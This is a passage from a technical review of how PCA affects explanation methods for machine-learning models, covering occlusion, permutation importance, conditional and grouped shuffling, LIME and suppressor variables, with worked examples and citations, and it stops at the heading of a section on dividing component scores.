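Salih (2026), in *Explainability Challenges in Medical AI*, argues that PCA may be unsuitable for medical models that clinicians have to understand. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, which contains an earlier version of the argument, describes a model that receives five components computed from ten features. An explanation technique finds that the first component matters most, but a clinician cannot express that finding in units. An analyst could map the components back to the features, but Salih argues that each feature's contribution is "allocated into several components", which makes its effect on the output hard to state precisely.

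The point about units is correct for component scores, but it does not apply when the analyst perturbs a feature before the projection. Standardization changes the units too, but it is easy to undo, so a doctor can still explain the effect of one extra kilogram, contrary to the 2024 version's claim. If x1 is weight with a standard deviation of 12 kg, one extra kilogram raises the pipeline's prediction by 1/12.

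The point about dispersed contributions has less support from the algebra. For the pair of components rotated by 45°, feature x1 has loadings of 0.5 and −0.5, and g has coefficients of 1.71 and −0.29. Raising x1 by 1 therefore adds 0.85 through one component and 0.15 through the other, for a total of exactly 1. When g is nonlinear, the effects through separate components may not add up this way, but running the pipeline on the altered features still gives the exact total.

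Information is lost because several features share a component, whether or not each feature is spread over several components. At (1, −1, 0), x1 and x2 both load on a single retained component, and their effects still cannot be recovered from its score. Salih's conclusion is therefore right for a clinician who has only the component scores. Researchers do report such scores. The HIV study names the 3rd, 25th and 11th components as the most influential and calls them "latent molecular descriptors", but a chemist cannot tell from that label which property of a peptide to change.

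Salih advises avoiding PCA when interpretability matters most, and otherwise making a rigorous attempt to map the components' contributions back to the features. An analyst who can query the whole pipeline can do better by perturbing the features directly. PCA can still prevent a model from distinguishing x1 from x2, though, and in medicine that may be reason enough to avoid PCA. Salih describes the commentary as conceptual and leaves tests on clinical datasets to future work.

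### Components with a meaning of their own

Sometimes a component corresponds to something a specialist would recognize, so its score can be interpreted directly. Jolliffe and Cadima applied PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from *Kuehneotherium*, an early mammal, and possibly a related species. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and all its loadings have the same sign, so they read it as overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts the teeth's lengths with their heights and widths, so it describes an aspect of shape. If a model used these two components to identify the species, occluding the first would give a tooth average size and leave its shape component unchanged.

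This reading is reasonable partly because all nine measurements are in the same units and the loadings follow a simple pattern. The two components are also unlikely to swap or blend in another sample of similar teeth, because the second variance is 79% below the first. That is well beyond the threshold of about 47% that Szwagier and Pennec's formula gives for 88 samples. The sign is still arbitrary, and in Jolliffe and Cadima's plot the large teeth have low values on the size component.

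## Permutation importance for features and for components

Permutation importance measures a rise in error, so it uses the true values of the target as well as the model's predictions, while occlusion uses only the predictions. After PCA, an analyst can shuffle either an original feature or a component. The scores differ partly because the pipeline's errors are related to the original features but not to the retained components.

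### A formula for linear models

Suppose a linear model gives feature j the weight β_j, and let r = y − f(x) be the residual, the part of the target that the model misses. Shuffling replaces x_j with a value x_j′ from another case, so the residual becomes r + β_j(x_j − x_j′). The mean squared error rises by

β_j² · E[(x_j − x_j′)²] + 2β_j · E[r(x_j − x_j′)].

Two independent values of x_j differ by an average squared amount of 2Var(x_j). The replacement x_j′ has no relation to r, so the second expectation is just the covariance of r and x_j. This gives

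importance of feature j = 2β_j² · Var(x_j) + 2β_j · Cov(r, x_j).

The first term measures how strongly the model responds to the feature, and the second depends on the model's errors. If the model gives x_j too little weight, shuffling it increases the error by more than the first term. If the model gives x_j too much weight, shuffling also removes some of the existing error, so the score is lower.

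Least squares weights leave the residual uncorrelated with every input, so the second term is zero for a model's own inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use this in *Please Stop Permuting Features* to prove that only the first term remains. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives the same result by assuming the model has learned the true weights.

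Neither argument covers the original features of a PCA pipeline. The inputs of g are the retained components, so the residual is uncorrelated with those. An original feature, however, is a weighted sum of all the components, including the discarded ones, and therefore

Cov(r, x_j) = Σ w_jm · Cov(r, z_m), summed over the discarded components.

In the running example, the residual is x1 − x2, which lies entirely along the discarded component. Its covariance is 0.2 with x1, −0.2 with x2 and 0 with x3.

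The second term is exactly zero only for least squares on the training data. Regularization shrinks the weights and so makes the term nonzero. If the inputs are uncorrelated, as components are, the formula simplifies to 2β_j · Cov(y, x_j), which *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) also derives. If regularization halved the coefficient of z1, the score of z1 would fall by half, although the first term alone would fall by three quarters.

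According to *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013), such simple expressions depend on an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately to the prediction. For other models, the score is the average squared change in the prediction plus a term involving the residual. For components, that second term is still zero if g predicts the average target at every combination of component values.

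### Scores for the running example

The formula gives these scores for the pipeline f = x1 + x2 + x3:

| Shuffled input | First term | Second term | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| x2 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| x3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| z1 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| z2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The score of 2.4 measures how much the pipeline's accuracy depends on each person having their own value of x1 while x2 and x3 stay in place. A hospital could use it to estimate how much the error would rise if a clerk mixed up the x1 column. The score of 7.2 measures how much g depends on z1. Clerks don't record z1, but mixing up x1 and x2 together, so that each person received both values from the same other person, would also raise the error by 7.2.

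The separate scores for x1 and x2 add up to only 4.0. The missing 3.2 comes from the correlation between the features, which raises the variance of x1 + x2 from 2 to 3.6. Hooker and Mentch note that separate scores do not show the joint importance of a correlated pair. Dividing 7.2 between x1 and x2 requires an additional rule, because the score does not determine the split.

Because g responds equally to x1 and x2, the difference between 2.4 and 1.6 cannot come from g. It comes from the target values in the test data. The three targets that gave the pipeline identical occlusion scores make this visible:

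| Target | Scores for x1, x2, x3 | Scores for z1, z2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x1 + x3 | 2.4, 1.6, 2.0 | 7.2, 2.0 |
| 2x2 + x3 | 1.6, 2.4, 2.0 | 7.2, 2.0 |
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 7.2, 2.0 |

The pipeline is the same in every row, so shuffling the original features can show a difference between x1 and x2 that the model never learned. This difference is not evidence that the model prefers x1. A score can also be negative. The target 7x1 − 5x2 + x3 leads to the same pipeline, and shuffling x2 then lowers the error by 0.4, because the pipeline gives x2 a positive weight while the target gives it a negative one.

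Like occlusion scores, the component scores change when PCA rotates the components. With a correlation of 0.25 between x1 and x2, the scores are 5 and 2. A rotation of 8°, the typical error in the components' directions with 1,000 samples, changes them to about 5.9 and 1.3 one way or 4.0 and 2.8 the other. Shuffling both components together raises the prediction error by 7 at any rotation.

### Shuffling creates inputs that do not occur

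Shuffling one feature breaks its relationship with the others. If a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for them. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou tested how much this distorts importance scores. They simulated ten features and a target that is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise, with a weight of 1 for each of features 1 to 5 and 1.2 for feature 9. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and repeated the simulation 50 times.

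When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them in the order of their true weights. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of about 0.9. The forests and neural networks now ranked these two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9. The linear models kept the correct order.

A smaller simulation shows how the distortion arises. The target depended only on x1, but x2 was strongly correlated with x1. Where there were data, the forest's predictions correctly did not depend on x2. There were no data in the corners where one feature is high and the other low, so each tree predicted an average from one end of the data or the other, depending on whether it had split on x1 or x2. Changing x2 alone moved cases into these corners, so the predictions changed and x2 appeared important. The neural networks were also unreliable in the corners,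 but because their predictions there varied widely from one training run to the next.

Whether this makes the scores wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou treat the score as an estimate of what the true relationship would give, and by that standard it is biased. They set aside the "model audit", in which the analyst only wants to describe a fixed model. For an audit, the shuffled score accurately measures how the model performs on shuffled data, though an auditor may care little about its predictions for impossible cases such as pregnant men.

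### How the projection changes this

PCA removes part of this problem, as it does for occlusion. To measure how unusual a change is, one can square its movement along each component, divide by that component's variance and add up the results. For a change of 1 in feature j, this gives

Σ w_jm² / λ_m, summed over all components, where λ_m is the variance of component m.

For x1, the retained component z1 contributes 0.5/1.8 = 0.28 and the discarded component contributes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, for a total of 2.78. The model therefore receives half of the squared change but only a tenth of this total, which measures how unusual the change is. For x3, which is uncorrelated with the other two features, the total is 1 and all of it reaches the model.

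If the features are jointly normal, x1 − x2 lies more than three standard deviations from its mean in about 0.3% of real cases. Shuffling x1 across the whole dataset raises that share to 18%. A random forest trained on x1 and x2 would have to extrapolate for many of these cases, but a forest trained on z1 and z2 would not, because shuffling x1 lowers the variance of z1 from 1.8 to 1, which brings its values closer to the mean.

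This protection depends on discarding the components with the smallest variances. If the analyst kept all three components to improve accuracy, the full 2.78 would reach the model. A pipeline that keeps many components may keep some with very small variances, and even a slight movement along one of these can be highly unusual.

The calculation also uses only variances and covariances, so it misses other kinds of dependence. Suppose x3 = (z1²/1.8 − 1)/√2. Then x3 would still have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with x1 and x2, so PCA would return the same components. Everyone with an average z1 would have x3 = −0.71. Shuffling z1 could give an average z1 to someone with x3 = 0.88, which occurs only when z1 is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. Neither value is extreme, but the two never occur together. Shuffling x1 can also produce impossible combinations, because it changes z1 but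 not x3.

Uncorrelated components are therefore safe to shuffle separately only if they are also independent, as they are when the data are jointly normal. The shuffled components then have the same joint distribution as the real ones, so the model does not have to extrapolate.

A case from gamma-ray astronomy lies between these extremes. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) warns about shuffling image measurements that are related by a formula. One of them, light density, is the logarithm of the image's total light divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling any one of the four measurements produces combinations that no image could have. If the analyst took logarithms of the other three before PCA, the relationship would be linear, and PCA would discard the zero-variance component along which any violation would lie.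 Without those logarithms, the relationship is curved and PCA cannot isolate it in this way.

### Conditional permutation

Another remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are alike in the other features. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) explains the idea with hospital data. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, partly because they treat sicker patients. Among patients who are equally ill, the association disappears. Complication rates would therefore look important if they were shuffled across all patients, but not if they were shuffled only among equally ill patients.

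The splits in a random forest can define which cases are alike. For each tree, Strobl and colleagues divide the data into a grid at the points where the tree splits features other than the one being assessed. They shuffle the assessed feature within each cell, record the loss of accuracy on cases that the tree was not trained on, and average over the trees. In their experiments, they built the grid using only features whose correlation with the shuffled one was at least 0.2.

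They tested conditional shuffling on twelve simulated features, of which the first four were correlated at 0.9. Features 1 and 2 affected the target as strongly as features 5 and 6, which were independent. Ordinary shuffling greatly overestimated the importance of the correlated features. Conditional shuffling gave features 1, 2, 5 and 6 nearly equal scores, though it still somewhat overestimated correlated features with little or no effect. In a dataset of 310 amino acid sequences with 104 features, the polarity at one position rose from 11th place under ordinary shuffling to 7th under conditional shuffling, moving ahead of two features that were correlated with influential ones.

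Exact conditional shuffling should not produce the near-equality seen in the simulation. For a least-squares model, Hooker and Mentch show that the conditional score is 2β_j² times the variance that feature j has left once the other features are known. With four features correlated at 0.9, that is 13% of the original variance, so feature 1 should score about an eighth as much as feature 5. The grid was probably too coarse to hold the correlated features fixed. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* tested the same method with larger trees. When each split could choose among three or eight features, the independent features scored higher than equally influential correlated ones, although their scores varied widely between simulations.

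In the running example, exact conditional shuffling is easy to carry out. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a method that regresses the feature on the others and redraws only the regression's residuals. For x1, each person keeps their own predicted value, 0.8·x2, and receives someone else's deviation from it. This is exact for jointly normal features. The scores are:

| Model and method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
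|---|---|---|---|
| Model h, ordinary shuffling | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Model h, conditional shuffling | 2.88 | 0 | 2 |
| Pipeline, ordinary shuffling | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Pipeline, conditional shuffling | 1.44 | 0 | 2 |

x2 scores zero in the last row even though the pipeline gives it a weight of 1. Once x1 and x3 are known, x2 adds no information about the target, so replacing it with another value that fits the person's x1 leaves the average error unchanged for any model. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes this as double robustness, meaning that either a good model or a good way of drawing replacement values is enough to identify features that add nothing.

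Conditional shuffling thus recovers a fact about the target that the model could not learn after PCA. With ordinary shuffling, x2 would look important no matter how much data the analyst collected. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) proves that an irrelevant but correlated feature can keep a nonzero score even as the test set grows without limit. More training data would not help in this pipeline either, because the projection forces x1 and x2 to have equal weights.

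For someone auditing the pipeline, however, the same zero is misleading. If a laboratory reported a patient's x2 as 3 too high, the predicted risk would rise by 3. A doctor who took the conditional score to mean that the model ignores x2 would not expect this. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* makes the related point that, with ordinary shuffling, giving a high score to a feature with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance when features are correlated.

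Recent papers disagree about which concept analysts should prefer. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), including Cynthia Rudin, who had helped to extend ordinary permutation importance to all models, call methods based on unrestricted shuffling flawed. They propose conditional replacements and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that conditional shuffling can substantially underestimate importance when features are highly correlated. The running example supports this objection. If x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.99, the conditional score of x1 for model h would fall to 0.16, compared with 2 for x3, even though x1 has twice the weight of x3.

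Conditional shuffling measures what a feature adds to the others, much as removing the feature and retraining would. For model h, half of the conditional score of x1 is 1.44, exactly the error of a model retrained without x1. This number is useful to an analyst deciding whether to stop collecting x1. It is less useful for deciding which of two overlapping measurements drives the target, because each can lower the other's score.

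A large gap between the ordinary and conditional scores is not proof of extrapolation either. In simulations, *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for biased scores, found that ordinary shuffling gave correlated features much higher scores than conditional shuffling did, while independent features scored about the same under both. It interprets the gap as inflation. But in model h, x1 has an ordinary score of 8 and a conditional score of 2.88, even though the model's predictions are correct for every possible input. Part of the gap exists because the two methods measure different things.

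Software lets analysts choose a point between ordinary and conditional shuffling. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) lets them specify which features to hold fixed. Holding none fixed gives ordinary shuffling, and holding all the others fixed gives conditional shuffling. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) treat the threshold for including a feature in the grid as a similar way to move between the two. Judging whether a score differs from zero remains difficult because, according to *Semi-knockoffs*, standard t-tests are invalid for conditional scores.

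For independent components, no such choice arises. Knowing z2 does not narrow down z1, so ordinary and conditional shuffling both give 7.2 and 2.0.

### Shuffling features in groups

Analysts can also avoid many impossible combinations by shuffling correlated features together. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines a grouped score in which each case receives the values for a whole group of features from one other case. This preserves relationships within the group and breaks only those between the group and the remaining features. In the running example, the group {x1, x2} is independent of x3 if the data are jointly normal, so shuffling the group creates no unusual inputs, even for a model trained on all three features.

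The grouped scores are 7.2 for {x1, x2} and 2 for x3, the same as the component scores, because x1 and x2 affect g only through z1, and z1 depends on no other feature. In most data, features load on several components, and shuffling one component does not correspond to shuffling any group of features. An eigenface involves every pixel, so the only group that contains them all is the whole image.

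How well grouping works depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features. Groups 1 and 2 were near copies of each other, and group 3 was almost uncorrelated with both. The target gave the signal shared by groups 1 and 2 twice the weight of the signal in group 3. A support vector machine trained on all the features gave these results:

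| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in error when shuffled | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Rise in error when removed before retraining | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |

The trained model used both copies, but a retrained model could work with only one. Shuffling group 1 alone also produced cases where the copies disagreed, which almost never happens in the data. Shuffling both together as a single group would prevent these disagreements and measure the importance of the signal the copies share.

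Grouped importance scores accurately reflect what the model has learned, even when that differs from the groups' actual influence on the target. In another simulation by Au and colleagues, three groups had the same influence on the target but different correlations among their own features. In models that included random forests, the group with the weakest correlations scored, on average, less than half as much as the group with the strongest. The forests chose features from the strongly correlated group more often for their first splits, whether or not those features influenced the target.

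Large groups also tend to score higher because they contain more features. Au and colleagues show that dividing by the number of features can overcorrect. They compared a group of six features, two of them relevant, with a group of two features, one of them relevant. All the relevant features had equal effects, and the larger group scored about twice as high. Dividing by group size would rank the smaller group first, even though the larger one contains more information about the target.

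The main practical advantage of groups over components is that people can choose groups that already have names. Au and colleagues sorted 1,821 features recorded by smartphones into five kinds of behaviour and trained a random forest on them to predict conscientiousness, a personality trait. Shuffling all the app usage features raised the mean squared error by 0.028, compared with 0.009 for overall phone usage and at most 0.002 for music, communication or mobility. A psychologist can interpret these scores without looking at a table of loadings. But when Au and colleagues removed the app features and retrained the model, the error rose by only 0.011, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across the test splits, so other behaviours may contain much of the same information.

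## LIME fitted on features and on components

LIME changes many inputs at once and uses regression to separate their effects, whereas occlusion and permutation importance change one input or one group of inputs at a time. The analyst has to decide how to draw the perturbed copies, how to weight them and how simple to make the surrogate. After PCA, each of these choices works differently for features and for components.

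### Two places to fit the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues let the surrogate use different inputs from the model, as long as the analyst can convert each perturbed copy into the model's input. In a PCA pipeline, the projection does this conversion. The analyst can draw perturbed copies in the original features, project them, run g and regress the predictions on the original features, without mapping components back to features. Alternatively, the analyst can draw component values, run g on them directly and regress the predictions on the components.

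The LIME software for tables takes training data and a prediction function, and the two versions differ only in these arguments. For an explanation in features, the analyst supplies the original table and a function that projects its input before running g. For an explanation in components, the analyst supplies a table of component values and g.

### What the copies look like

According to its documentation, LIME samples continuous features from a normal distribution with the training mean and standard deviation, or optionally from one centred on the input being explained. The source code (copied on Hugging Face as *lime tabular*) draws every column independently. By default, it bins continuous features into quartiles, picks a quartile for each feature independently, and draws a value from within it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that even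 if two features are highly correlated in the training data, the perturbed copies do not reproduce that correlation.

If the features are standardized, independent draws give component m a variance of Σ_j w_jm², which is 1 for every component, whatever its variance in the data. In the running example, without binning, the copies compare with the data as follows:

| | Data | Copies drawn as features | Copies drawn as components |
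|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of z1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Variance of z2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the discarded component | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation of x1 and x2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The last column describes the reconstructions of the drawn components, in which x1 and x2 are always equal.

Independent draws suit components better than features because components are uncorrelated. If the data are jointly normal, copies drawn as components have the same distribution as the real inputs of g. Copies drawn as features have five times the real variance along the discarded component, which is harmless because g doesn't use that component. They also vary too little along z1. About 4.6% of real cases have a z1 more than two standard deviations from its mean, but only 0.7% of the copies do, so the surrogate has little data on how g behaves there.

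The opposite error is more serious. Suppose a pipeline retains a component with a variance of 0.01. If the copies are drawn in the same way as for features, the component has a variance of 1 in them. Its typical deviation from the mean is then ten times that in g's training data, so the surrogate describes how g extrapolates.

### Which copies count as close

Without binning, the software measures the distance between a copy and the original input in standard deviations. It weights the copy by exp(−distance²/2ν²), where the bandwidth ν is 0.75 times the square root of the number of input variables.

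Distances measured in features include changes that don't affect the model's prediction. The inputs (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.5, 1) have the same component values and so the same prediction. When LIME explains the first input in components, the second has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1, but in features the squared distance is 2 and the weight is 0.55. This difference in weights doesn't matter for a linear model, since the surrogate can fit every copy perfectly, but for a curved model it changes which copies influence the surrogate most.

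With the default binning, the squared distance is the number of features that are no longer in their original quartile. A copy in which every feature has changed quartile still has a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of features, so the explanation is much less local than the method's name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless recommend a large bandwidth, because all the coefficients shrink towards zero at very small bandwidths and can change erratically at intermediate ones. For a model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth varied.

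### Converting slopes

Suppose the surrogate is linear, uses the components' numerical values and includes all of them. It has the form s = b₀ + bᵀz, and since z = Wᵀ(x − μ), it is also

s = b₀ + (Wb)ᵀ(x − μ).

The slopes on the original features are therefore Wb. In the running example, LIME on the components returns slopes of √2 and 1. Multiplying by the loadings gives √2 · 1/√2 = 1 for x1, the same for x2, and 1 for x3. Because the pipeline is linear, LIME on the features also returns (1, 1, 1), even though its copies have a different distribution and different weights.

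The slope of √2 on z1 is the change in the prediction when z1 rises by 1 and z2 stays the same, which raises the reconstructed x1 and x2 together. The slope of 1 on x1 is the change when x1 rises by 1 and the other two features stay the same. The conversion works for slopes, but not for importance scores, because a slope does not depend on how far the input is from its mean. At (1, −1, 0), z1 and its occlusion score are both 0, but the slope on z1 is still √2.

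The software fits the surrogate to inputs divided by their standard deviations, which can spoil the conversion. It reports the slope of z1 as √2 · √1.8 = 1.90 instead of 1.41. Multiplying the reported slopes by the loadings then gives (1.34, 1.34, 1), which makes x1 and x2 look a third more influential than x3. Dividing each reported slope by its component's standard deviation before multiplying by the loadings gives the correct result.

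### When converted slopes differ from LIME on features

The vector Wb always describes the component surrogate correctly in terms of features, but it can differ from the vector LIME would have returned if the analyst had fitted the surrogate directly to features.

Curvature is one reason the two fits differ. Suppose g(z) = z1³, and the analyst centres the copies on the mean and weights them equally. When z1 is normal with variance v, the least-squares slope is E[z1⁴]/E[z1²] = 3v. LIME on the components draws z1 with a variance of 1.8 and returns a slope of 5.4, which converts to 3.82 for each of x1 and x2. LIME on the features gives z1 a variance of 1 and returns 2.12 for each. Both surrogates explain 60% of the variance in their copies' predictions, so the analyst can't use quality of fit to choose between them.

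If g is smooth, drawing copies very close to the input removes this discrepancy, because the coefficients of both surrogates then approach the model's gradient, which converts exactly between features and components. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its predictions are constant except where they jump.

Sparsity is another reason. If the analyst limits the surrogate to one component, LIME picks z1, which accounts for 78% of the variance in the predictions on its copies. The slope on z1 converts to feature slopes of (1, 1, 0). If the analyst allows two features instead, x1, x2 and x3 each account for a third of the variance because they are drawn independently, so LIME picks two by chance and may pick a different pair on another run. A short list of components may also convert to a long list of features. For example, a single eigenface would convert to slopes on practically all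 of the 1,850 pixels.

The default binning changes what a coefficient measures. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values that the software's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. If all the copies have equal weight, the coefficient of a feature is the average prediction for copies that stay in the input's bin minus the average for copies that leave it. For a linear model with slope a_j and p bins, this becomes

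a_j · (1/(p − 1)) · Σ_b (m* − m_b),

where m_b is the mean of the draws in bin b and m* is the mean in the input's own bin. This formula holds at any bandwidth.

If the features are normal and the draws follow the data within each quartile, the four means are −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. The pipeline then has these coefficients:

| Input | LIME on x1, x2, x3 | LIME on z1, z2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.69, 0.43, 1.69 | 3.22, 1.69 |
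| (0.5, 1.5, 1) | 0.43, 1.69, 1.69 | 3.22, 1.69 |

The two rows have the same component coefficients but different feature coefficients, so no formula can compute the feature coefficients from the component coefficients. Multiplying the component coefficients by the loadings gives 2.27 for both x1 and x2, which is wrong for both inputs.

Binned coefficients can also mislead when there is no PCA. An input with x1 = 0.7 gets the same explanation as one with x1 = 3, because both values are in the top quartile. With an odd number of bins, a feature whose value is in the middle bin can have a coefficient of zero however steeply the model responds to it. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features, where changing the number of bins from four to five moved every coefficient close to zero.

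Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had earlier analysed a simplified version of the software in *Explaining the Explainer* and found that the bandwidth could do the same. They explained the function 10x1 − 10x2, in which both features matter equally. The features' coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 removed x2 from the explanation. They concluded that analysts should not read much into the size of the coefficients. An analyst who wants an explanation in features is safer running LIME on the features through the whole pipeline than converting binned component coefficients, and safer still with binning turned off.

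### Suppressor variables

Even an accurate coefficient can belong to a feature that is unrelated to the target. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting each reading for the patient's age. The prediction then depends on age, although the disease does not. Age is a suppressor variable, which improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

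Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a model with two features. The target y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

x1 = y + noise, x2 = noise,

where the two noise terms are normal with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. Feature x2 is independent of the target. The best possible classifier nevertheless uses it to cancel some of the noise in x1, and gives the features weights in the ratio

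1 : −c·s1/s2.

In one of their settings, c is 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, so the ratio is 1 : −1.01 and the unrelated feature has slightly more weight than the informative one. Using the unrelated feature improves accuracy, because the classifier is right for 97% of cases, compared with 87% for a classifier that uses x1 alone.

LIME reproduces these weights. Wilming and colleagues infer this from Garreau and von Luxburg's result that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's slopes. Without binning, the surrogate matches the classifier's linear score exactly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) also provide experimental evidence in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They tested explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, on generated images in which they knew which pixels were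 related to the class. Most of the methods could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

Whether this is a fault in LIME depends on what people use the explanation for. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues argue that methods that do not meet this criterion cannot reliably help experts check a model, discover new associations or choose where to intervene. However, LIME correctly tells someone how the classifier responds to x2, since raising x2 does lower the score. It is a mistake to treat that answer as a fact about the disease. Ribeiro and colleagues encourage this reading by describing a patient's lack of fatigue as "evidence against" flu. The coefficient alone does not show whether fatigue is a sign of flu or only helps the model interpret another symptom.

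### Suppressors after PCA

PCA can prevent a classifier from using a suppressor to remove noise. In the setting above, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.53. After standardization, the first component is their sum divided by √2 and explains 77% of the variance. The best classifier's slopes on the standardized features are in the ratio 1 : −0.53, but a pipeline that keeps only the first component has to give both features the same slope. Feature x2 then adds noise to the prediction instead of removing it, and accuracy falls to 68%, well below the accuracy of x1 alone.

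LIME would report the equal slopes correctly. A reader would see x2 as evidence for the class y = 1, but the best classifier treats it as evidence against that class, although x2 is actually evidence neither for nor against it.

If the pipeline keeps both components, the classifier can cancel the noise again, but neither component looks like a suppressor. Because the components are uncorrelated with each other, a least-squares model gives a component a nonzero slope only if that component is correlated with the target. Both are correlated with it here, since x1 contributes to both. Converting their slopes back to features gives the ratio 1 : −0.53, and the suppressor reappears. An analyst therefore cannot conclude that every influential feature is related to the target just because every influential component is.

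One remedy is to replace each slope with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which Wilming and colleagues show is zero for the suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) adapts this idea to LIME by regressing the surrogate's output on data near the input, so the coefficients reflect how the features vary together in that region.

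The remedy has a drawback when features are correlated. Model h, trained on the original features of the running example, has slopes of (2, 0, 1). The covariances of its output with the features are (2, 1.6, 1), so x2 gets a large score even though h does not use it. These scores are useful for finding features related to the target, but misleading about which features the model uses.

### LIME on zones of a spectrum

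Some data have so many overlapping features that individual coefficients are of little use, whether or not the data are projected first. A Raman spectrum, for example, records how a substance scatters laser light and consists of hundreds of intensities at successive wavenumbers. Each peak covers many of these intensities, so changing just one produces a spectrum that no real substance would have.

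Contreras, Winterfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Zones-Based SHAP/LIME*, therefore perturb whole zones of the spectrum. They place the zone boundaries in the valleys between peaks, although a chemist can also choose them by hand. They can perturb a zone by replacing it with the same zone from another spectrum in the dataset. If the dataset is too small or uniform, they can sharpen or smooth the zone instead, though this may create unrealistic spectra. LIME then fits one coefficient to each zone.

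They tested this on a neural network that identifies eight kinds of edible oil. The training data contained 40 spectra of each oil, taken from four bottles, and the test data contained 30 from three other bottles. For a sesame oil spectrum with 584 intensities, ordinary LIME produced small coefficients that looked random. With the spectrum divided into 22 zones, the most relevant regions included those around 1,433 and 1,661 cm⁻¹, which are close to known fat peaks from CH₂ groups and carbon–carbon double bonds. Part of the improvement is probably statistical, because the surrogate has far fewer coefficients to estimate and each zone affects the prediction more than a single intensity does.

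The zone coefficients still varied from one run to the next. Contreras and colleagues therefore advise against LIME for Raman spectra and recommend SHAP on zones. With SHAP, the zones outside the top nine accounted for only 11% of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. For individual intensities, those outside the top nine accounted for 57% or 66%, depending on how the SHAP values were approximated. This comparison favours zones because nine of the 22 zones cover much more of the spectrum than nine of the 584 intensities.

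Agreement with known peaks is encouraging, but it cannot establish that an explanation is correct. A network might also use a region with no relevant peak to correct for background variation, and a chemist could mistake that region's coefficient for an error. Synthetic data allow a stricter test because the correct answers are known. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026), which explains spectral classifiers through zones chosen by experts, includes a synthetic benchmark alongside eight real datasets. Astronomers have the same problem with light from stars and galaxies. *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (2025) applies LIME to wavelength segments defined by equal division or by clustering.

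Zones would work equally well with a PCA pipeline. Contreras and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 77 principal components of the oil spectra, but only as a baseline for accuracy. It performed about as well as the neural network, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.82 compared with 0.80. To explain this classifier with LIME, an analyst could replace a zone in the original spectrum, project the result onto the components and run the classifier. Each LIME coefficient would then belong to a part of the spectrum that a chemist can name, even though every component may draw on the whole spectrum.

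## Converting component scores into feature scores

The slopes of a linear surrogate convert exactly from components to features, but occlusion, SHAP and permutation scores do not. To convert those scores, an analyst needs a back-projection rule, which divides each component's score among the features that load on it.

Perturbing the features and running the whole pipeline avoids this conversion, but it can be slow. Explaining only the final model can be faster because the model usually receives far fewer components than there are features, and because the fast, exact SHAP algorithms for decision trees do not cover a projection followed by a tree. According to its documentation page *Explanations*, CaTabRa, a machine-learning tool for tables, explains the final model by default and passes the scores back through the preprocessing. It explains the whole pipeline at once only if this fails.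 *Fast derivation of Shapley based feature importances through feature extraction methods* (2021) also aims to reduce computing time. It computes Shapley values after PCA and converts them into feature rankings for nanomaterials such as graphene oxide.

### Four ways to divide a score

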